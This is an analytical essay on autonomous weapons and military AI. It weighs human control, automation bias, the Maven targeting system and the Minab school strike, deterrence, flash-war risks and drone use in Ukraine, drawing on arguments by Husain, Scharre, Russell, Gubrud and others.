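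Little evidence supports the choice of five seconds. ARI cites research suggesting that people can hardly make sense of a situation in less than 3 seconds and gain little from waiting longer than about 7. One of the two studies behind these figures was a laboratory test of how quickly drivers in automated cars could take in the traffic around them. Deciding whether a stranger on a screen is a combatant is surely harder. ARI also writes that when an engagement lasts 10 seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual control becomes meaningless, which is hard to reconcile with a five-second rule. It calls the figure a minimum that cannot guarantee real oversight without training and well-designed displays.

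### People who approve without deciding

Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show that a person can be present without being in control. The operator of a US Patriot missile battery had less than ten seconds to react before it shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Army then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would have to take a deliberate step before firing. Days later an officer ordered launchers back to ready status, meaning only to prepare. The change triggered an automatic launch that destroyed a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot. According to the investigation ARI cites, the officer either didn't know this would happen or forgot in the heat of the moment.

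In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), the political theorist Elke Schwarz agrees with Husain that people cannot keep pace with such machines, but she sees speed as only part of the problem. She argues that people trust computers too readily, especially when short of time, which psychologists call automation bias. They also often cannot tell why a computer has chosen a target. Her example is an image-recognition program that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The researchers had picked the training pictures to produce this mistake, but a soldier would have no warning of a similar mistake that arose by accident.

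Husain and Allen argue that tired people fall back on quick, instinctive thinking, which makes machines better decision-makers. Schwarz argues that people working with computers also fall back on this kind of thinking, so a supervisor will tend to accept whatever the computer suggests. Husain concludes that commanders should leave most decisions to machines, but Schwarz fears that soldiers would then lose the ability to make moral judgements about killing. She doubts that anyone can have morally meaningful control over these weapons, but still wants the law to require it, as a minimum safeguard and as an answer to people who call full autonomy inevitable.

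Her argument also raises a problem for ban advocates. A treaty might permit a weapon because someone supervises it, even though the supervisor just approves everything. The same bias can affect an officer who approves each strike that a computer recommends, and no proposed ban on autonomous weapons would cover that arrangement.

Some defence analysts think people can control weapons that act at machine speed. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, argued in 2016 that people can often stay in the loop without losing much time, because they need only authorise the target and the missile can steer itself. This seems right for attacks on buildings and other fixed targets, but it doesn't show how carefully people will check a target before authorising it.

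### Maven and the Minab school strike

The United States used that arrangement on a huge scale against Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with the help of the Maven Smart System. The software company Palantir had by then expanded Maven far beyond searching drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) says Maven combined radar signals, satellite pictures and intercepted communications into one view of the battlefield, then suggested targets and which units and weapons to use against them. Officers could order a strike by clicking on a screen. They were supposed to review every target first, so Maven was not an autonomous weapon.

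A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. This does not prove that the reviews were a formality, because twenty teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour for each target, and planners had probably prepared part of the list before the war. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to check the intelligence and that mistakes would follow.

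On the first day, 28 February, a US cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, while Klare reports more than 170 deaths. The building had once belonged to a military base, and US intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school.

Anonymous officials mostly blamed people for the school strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reported that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers who did not compare them with older pictures had little reason to suspect a mistake. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the military's computer systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military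 used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Three sources later told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Klare considers it unclear whether AI played any part in the strike. He describes a preliminary military assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he also cites officials who thought new technology was an unlikely cause and spoke of "human error in wartime".

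Maven may have worked as Palantir designed it and still helped officers act on an old record before anyone checked it. But CNN's account does not fit automation bias very well, because the alerts were inside the Pentagon's own targeting platform. If the sources are right, officials were in a hurry, so they trusted the old data despite the computer's warnings.

Husain's argument for speed does not excuse that hurry. The school was a fixed building, and the United States had chosen when to start the war. It had a military reason to strike mobile missile launchers before Iran could move them, but someone could have spent another day checking the school.

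Human approval didn't protect the children either. A program that connected the analyst's note to the target list might have stopped the attack, but Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features. O'Connor also recalls the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Radar data showed the plane climbing, but the ship's overwhelmed crew believed it was descending to attack. Husain hopes machines will prevent this sort of human failure.

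There is little sign so far that AI has made air strikes safer for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose when the United States introduced AI into its targeting in Somalia. AI may not have caused the rise, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, the year Project Maven began.

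Lewis thinks whether a person or a machine decides matters less than whether anyone checks the results afterwards. Husain's alternative to a ban needs such checks too. The Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme within weeks of the Minab strike, but it had no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus. By 26 November, almost nine months after the missile hit the school, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

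## Whether autonomous weapons deter war or make it more likely

In 2017 Fifth Domain asked Husain whether hyperwar would force a rethink of deterrence. He said it would, because the "basic calculations" behind a credible deterrent might shift.

### How many weapons make a deterrent

He began with ballistic missiles. Suppose, for illustration, that a government believes it can deter an attack as long as ten of its missiles would get through in retaliation. If the enemy's defences stop half of all missiles, the government needs 20. If AI improves those defences until they stop 80%, it needs 50. If AI in the missiles' guidance cuts the interception rate to 20%, it needs 13. In general, it needs *k*/(1 − *s*) missiles, where *k* is how many must get through and *s* is the share the defences stop.

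Husain said that the numbers would change, but did not say in which direction. The direction matters because a country that improves its defences gives its rival a reason to build more missiles. Paul Scharre told 80,000 Hours that China's nuclear build-up is probably in part a reaction to American drones, satellites and other systems that make China feel its arsenal is vulnerable.

Husain's next example was the aircraft carrier. Since the Second World War, few countries have been able to challenge an American carrier group seriously. He doubted that this would last once an enemy could send AI-guided cruise missiles, unmanned combat aircraft and swarms of small, fast hydrofoils. The United States has also long been able to afford better-trained pilots than its enemies, but Husain expected this advantage to shrink. An old fighter without a cockpit can make turns that would injure a pilot, and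 its software can learn in simulation and never tires.

Deterrence depends on what the enemy believes before a fight, rather than on who would win it. Governments can count each other's ships and tanks, but Scharre points out that they cannot easily tell whose swarming algorithm is better without fighting. Each might think its own is better. A country could demonstrate its swarm in an exercise, but a revealing demonstration would also help the enemy learn how to jam or fool it.

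Taiwan offers a more concrete case for deterrence than any of Husain's examples. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons there because jamming could make communication impossible. A Chinese invasion force would have to cross the strait in ships. Its commanders could discount remotely piloted drones if they expected to jam them, but not drones that needed no radio link. A ban limited to weapons that target people would leave these anti-ship drones legal.

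### Drone swarms against nuclear missiles

On 1 March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new Russian weapons and showed an animation of a Sarmat missile releasing warheads towards Florida. Husain and the writer August Cole replied in *Putin Says Russia's New Weapons Can't Be Beat* (Defense One, 2018). They imagined unmanned submarines surfacing off the Florida coast and launching hundreds of electric quadcopters. Thousands of tiny satellites would alert the drones to the missile. The drones, some carrying fragmentation charges and others fuel-air explosives, would form layers to intercept warheads falling at Mach 20.

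At roughly 6 km per second, a warhead covers 10 km in less than two seconds. A quadcopter flying at 30 metres per second would move less than 60 metres in that time, so it would already have to be almost in the warhead's path. It would also need more than five minutes to climb 10 km. Cole and Husain admitted there were problems with power and sensors but called them surmountable. They disclosed that SparkCognition had filed patents on the concept, but they reported no test of it.

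Even if the swarm worked, it would be a weak argument against most proposed bans. Stuart Russell explains in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology) that he excludes antimissile systems from his objection because they attack missiles, not people. The swarm also might not ease tensions with Russia. Cole and Husain wanted an unconventional defence partly because more conventional missile defences would support Putin's claim that NATO is encircling Russia. But Moscow fears missile defence because it could stop Russian retaliation, which a successful swarm would also do.

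### Why an advantage does not rule out a mutual ban

In *Business Talks*, an interview with the Slovak think tank GLOBSEC, Husain said that any technology that exists will be used, and that "those who opt out" put themselves at a substantial disadvantage. This is a good reason for a country not to give up autonomous weapons on its own, but it is an argument against a mutual ban only if a rival would probably break the ban or refuse to join it.

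In the same interview, he illustrated the gap with a story he credited to John Allen. In the first version, a cyberattack and autonomous weapons cripple an American destroyer before its crew can react. In the second, set in 2027, an AI defence detects the intrusion within microseconds, warns the fleet and helps the captain defeat an incoming swarm.

The second ship's AI leaves its crew much better off, but it doesn't deter the enemy, who attacks in both versions of the story. The 2015 open letter's ban on offensive autonomous weapons would have forbidden the attacking swarm and allowed the ship's defences. If the enemy had obeyed the ban, the captain would have had no swarm to fight, though Husain would answer that the enemy would not have obeyed it.

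### Fewer deaths in each war, but perhaps more wars

Husain's hope that swarms could confirm a target and strike it with little explosive has some precedent. Scharre notes that bombers in the Second World War devastated whole cities to hit factories and bridges. He adds that guided bombs later let air forces destroy the same kinds of target with far fewer civilian deaths, and that the public came to expect fewer.

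In their 2018 U.S. Naval Institute article, Allen and Husain acknowledged that autonomous weapons might make war more likely. They predicted fewer civilian casualties, but added that this could make conventional wars "easier to sell in political terms". They worried that leaders who lost only machines might abuse their new freedom of action and provoke reprisals. They also expected small, rich countries to project power far beyond their borders, and regional powers with nuclear weapons to act more freely against their rivals. They left open whether greater conflict would follow, and concluded that the United States should prepare for it.

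The concession matters because fewer deaths per war does not guarantee fewer deaths overall. If each war killed 40% fewer people but governments fought twice as many wars, total deaths would rise by 20%.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, build their whole case on this problem. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons follow basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than soldiers do. Even then, they argue, a strong country could invade a weak one with less opposition at home, because fewer of its own soldiers would die. The weaker country, unable to kill the invader's soldiers on the battlefield, might turn to terrorism and assassination. Leaders of equally strong countries might start small clashes more readily, and some of those could escalate. War crimes would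 also be easier to hide with fewer people present. Better AI would make these problems worse, since it would let armies replace more soldiers.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues' argument is plausible, but they have no record of wars that autonomous weapons caused. Remotely piloted drones also keep soldiers out of danger, so a ban on autonomy alone would leave much of the problem in place. They would prefer a full international ban on weapons that make lethal decisions without direct human involvement, but they think major powers have gone too far for that to be likely. As a fallback, they want any government that uses these weapons to keep a significant number of its own soldiers on the battlefield, which seems to address the problem more directly.

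Governments also differ in how much their own casualties restrain them. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine after hundreds of thousands of its soldiers were killed or wounded. If democracies are more sensitive to losses, autonomous weapons would remove a restraint that affects them more than other governments. That could make it easier for them to start an unwise invasion. It could also help deterrence, because an American promise to defend Taiwan is easier to believe if fewer Americans would die keeping it.

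Russell doubts that wars between machines would spare people. If countries could settle disputes by letting robots fight, he writes, they could also settle them by playing tiddlywinks. He thinks wars end when one side can no longer bear the death and destruction. Scharre largely agrees and recalls that the inventor of the Gatling gun hoped it would save lives by reducing the number of soldiers needed. Machine guns instead contributed to the slaughter of the First World War.

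### Cheap weapons for killing on a large scale

Russell's main fear is that a few people could use autonomous weapons to kill a great many. He describes a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill someone at close range. A shipping container might hold a million of them. A million remotely piloted drones would need about a million operators, but one person could launch a million autonomous ones and direct them to kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or the members of one ethnic group.

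He calls the scenario speculative. Drones that small would have short ranges, and wind, nets or closed doors would stop some of them. But an attacker would not need a million drones to commit a massacre. Russell also points out that an attack could grow gradually from ten deaths to a hundred thousand, without crossing an obvious line like the first use of a nuclear bomb.

Deterrence would work badly here because a government can threaten retaliation only against an attacker it can identify, and a group that bought its drones and left the container at a port might remain unknown. The precision of Husain's swarm does not resolve this objection, because a program that can find one terrorist commander in a crowd could also find a journalist or a political opponent.

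In late 2019 Russell met with a small group of supporters and opponents of a ban, and they discussed a compromise. Countries would set a minimum size and explosive payload for autonomous weapons, which would rule out tiny anti-personnel drones but allow autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Russell considers the compromise better than nothing, but he worries that it would establish the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would keep pressing for smaller weapons. Husain should find this ban easier to accept than most, since it would allow almost every weapon he wants the United States to build.

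### Arms races and flash wars

Mark Gubrud, one of the two physicists who proposed keeping a record of each attack, considers autonomous weapons dangerous even if they hit only lawful targets. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* he argues that nuclear-armed countries are pushing each other into an arms race. Russia's deputy prime minister cited American projects when he called for weapons that "strike on their own". Husain reasons the same way from the American side in a later Forbes article, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *Hyperwar Ascendant*. He welcomes the Pentagon's Replicator programme, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, as a way to counter China.

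Gubrud also fears accidents. During several Cold War scares, one or a few people declined to take the next step towards nuclear war. Autonomous weapons would take that step if they were programmed to. Rival armies also design these weapons' programs in secret, so nobody can test beforehand how the programs will react to each other.

Scharre calls the result a possible "flash war", after stock market flash crashes. In May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% and largely recovered within about half an hour, as trading programs reacted to one another. For a military version, suppose two countries' drones patrol the same strait, and each side's program answers every shot with two. One drone fires by mistake. The other side fires two shots, the first side fires four, and the tenth reply is 1,024 shots. At five seconds per reply, this takes 50 seconds. If each program answered with half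 as many shots as it received, the exchange would die out.

Stock exchanges can halt trading for everyone, but nobody can halt a war that way. Scharre therefore wants armies to build "human circuit breakers" into their own systems, so that a weapon stops at some limit until a person lets it continue. In the example, a limit of ten shots per reply would stop the exchange of fire after 15 seconds. The limit would help even if only one side had it, as long as the other side's program fired only in reply. If the enemy kept attacking, the side that paused could lose its whole patrol.

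Scharre also proposes an agreement on how autonomous craft should behave near one another in peacetime, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement. Gubrud had already rejected Scharre's earlier call for such "rules of the road". Gubrud argues that the weapons may already be fighting by the time people recognise a false alarm, and that countries that cannot agree on a simple ban are unlikely to agree on complicated rules. The second point is doubtful, because although rules about keeping a safe distance may be more complicated than a ban, countries can sign them without giving up any weapons.

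Scharre acknowledges limits to the flash-war argument. Missiles and ships take time to travel, so a large missile exchange would last hours and an invasion at least days. He knows of no war that began purely by accident, and he doubts that a collision between drones would cause a full-scale war unless leaders wanted one. He worries that a machine's mistake during a crisis would make it harder for leaders to back down. Klare (2023), in *The Race to Amass the Most Drones Will Only Bring Us Closer*, adds that a country whose swarms were losing badly might be tempted to use nuclear weapons.

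Although he shares many of Gubrud's fears, Scharre calls a total ban "just not realistic", because no major military power supports one. He sees more hope in banning autonomous weapons that target people. Such weapons matter less to armies than those that attack radars or ships, and soldiers have no way to escape them comparable to climbing out of a targeted tank.

He also rejects the term "arms race". Scholars use it for rivals that drive each other's military spending above normal levels, and he cites a Bloomberg estimate, then a couple of years old, that AI took about 1% of the Pentagon's budget. Yet he warns of an "arms race in speed", in which each side removes people from decisions because the other might. Gubrud fears something similar. Such a race would not have to cost much, since a software change can remove a person from the loop.

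### What drones have done in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of Husain's predictions about cheap unmanned weapons, but it tests autonomy much less. Scharre said that the tens of thousands of drones at the front were mostly remotely controlled, with about one operator each, and did not really cooperate as a swarm. On many newer models, software steers the drone over the last stretch, but the pilot still chooses the target, so these are not autonomous weapons either.

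In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. A source quoted in Vasyl Martyshchenko's Radio Svoboda report on Ukraine's use of AI says that drone software can spot a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) sees the war pushing both armies towards full autonomy. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to Kakissis (2026) in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*.

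Drones clearly work. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that they accounted for more than 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told Gardels in *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here* that in March 2026 Ukrainian drone units caused 96% of Russian casualties. Schmidt's figure broadly agrees with Fedorov's, though he has a stake in the matter because his company Perennial Autonomy is a key player in Ukraine's adoption of military AI, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026).

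Drones have helped both Ukraine and Russia. Livingstone reported in *‘We don’t have infantry’* (2026) that Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers than Russia, increasingly holds its front line with machines. Scharre thinks drones have made the front more static, because neither army can gather troops for an assault without being seen. But the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) credits new Russian drone tactics, including strikes just behind the front, with helping Russia advance on important towns.

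The effect on civilians depends largely on who uses the drones. Schmidt said that trained operators had caused "minimal collateral damage" in the engagements he had seen, and a small drone flying through one window is less destructive than artillery levelling the street. But UN human rights monitors found that short-range drones had killed at least 395 civilians by the end of April 2025, and attributed most of the casualties to Russian forces. A UN commission concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson were crimes against humanity. The pilots could see their victims on camera, and neither the drones' precision nor human control protected people whom the pilots meant to kill.

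Russia also launches long-range Shahed drones at Ukrainian cities, more than 5,000 in a typical month according to CSIS's *The New Salvo War*. One raid in September 2025 used over 800 munitions, mostly Shaheds, killed at least four civilians and set fire to the government's headquarters in Kyiv. CSIS's *Russia's Massed Strikes* treats such raids as coercion, an attempt to force Ukraine to give in. Most Shaheds fly to coordinates that people have chosen, so they too provide little evidence about the effects of autonomy.

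None of this proves that drones deter war. Ukraine had few drones when Russia invaded in 2022, so the invasion does not show that a large drone force would have failed to deter Russia. Putin may have invaded even if Ukraine had had such a force, since he badly underestimated Ukraine's will to fight. A government that has watched the war might now hesitate to invade a neighbour that has a hundred thousand drones, but the evidence would be the absence of an invasion, which could have many other causes.

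The nearest thing to deterrence has happened at sea. Scharre estimates that Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and used them to sink or damage warships worth hundreds of millions. Russia moved much of its Black Sea Fleet from Crimea to Novorossiysk, farther from Ukraine, because staying risked too many losses. Husain had predicted in 2017 that cheap drones would make poorly defended warships hardly worth sending out of port. But he meant autonomous swarms, and Ukraine mostly used boats that people steered remotely.
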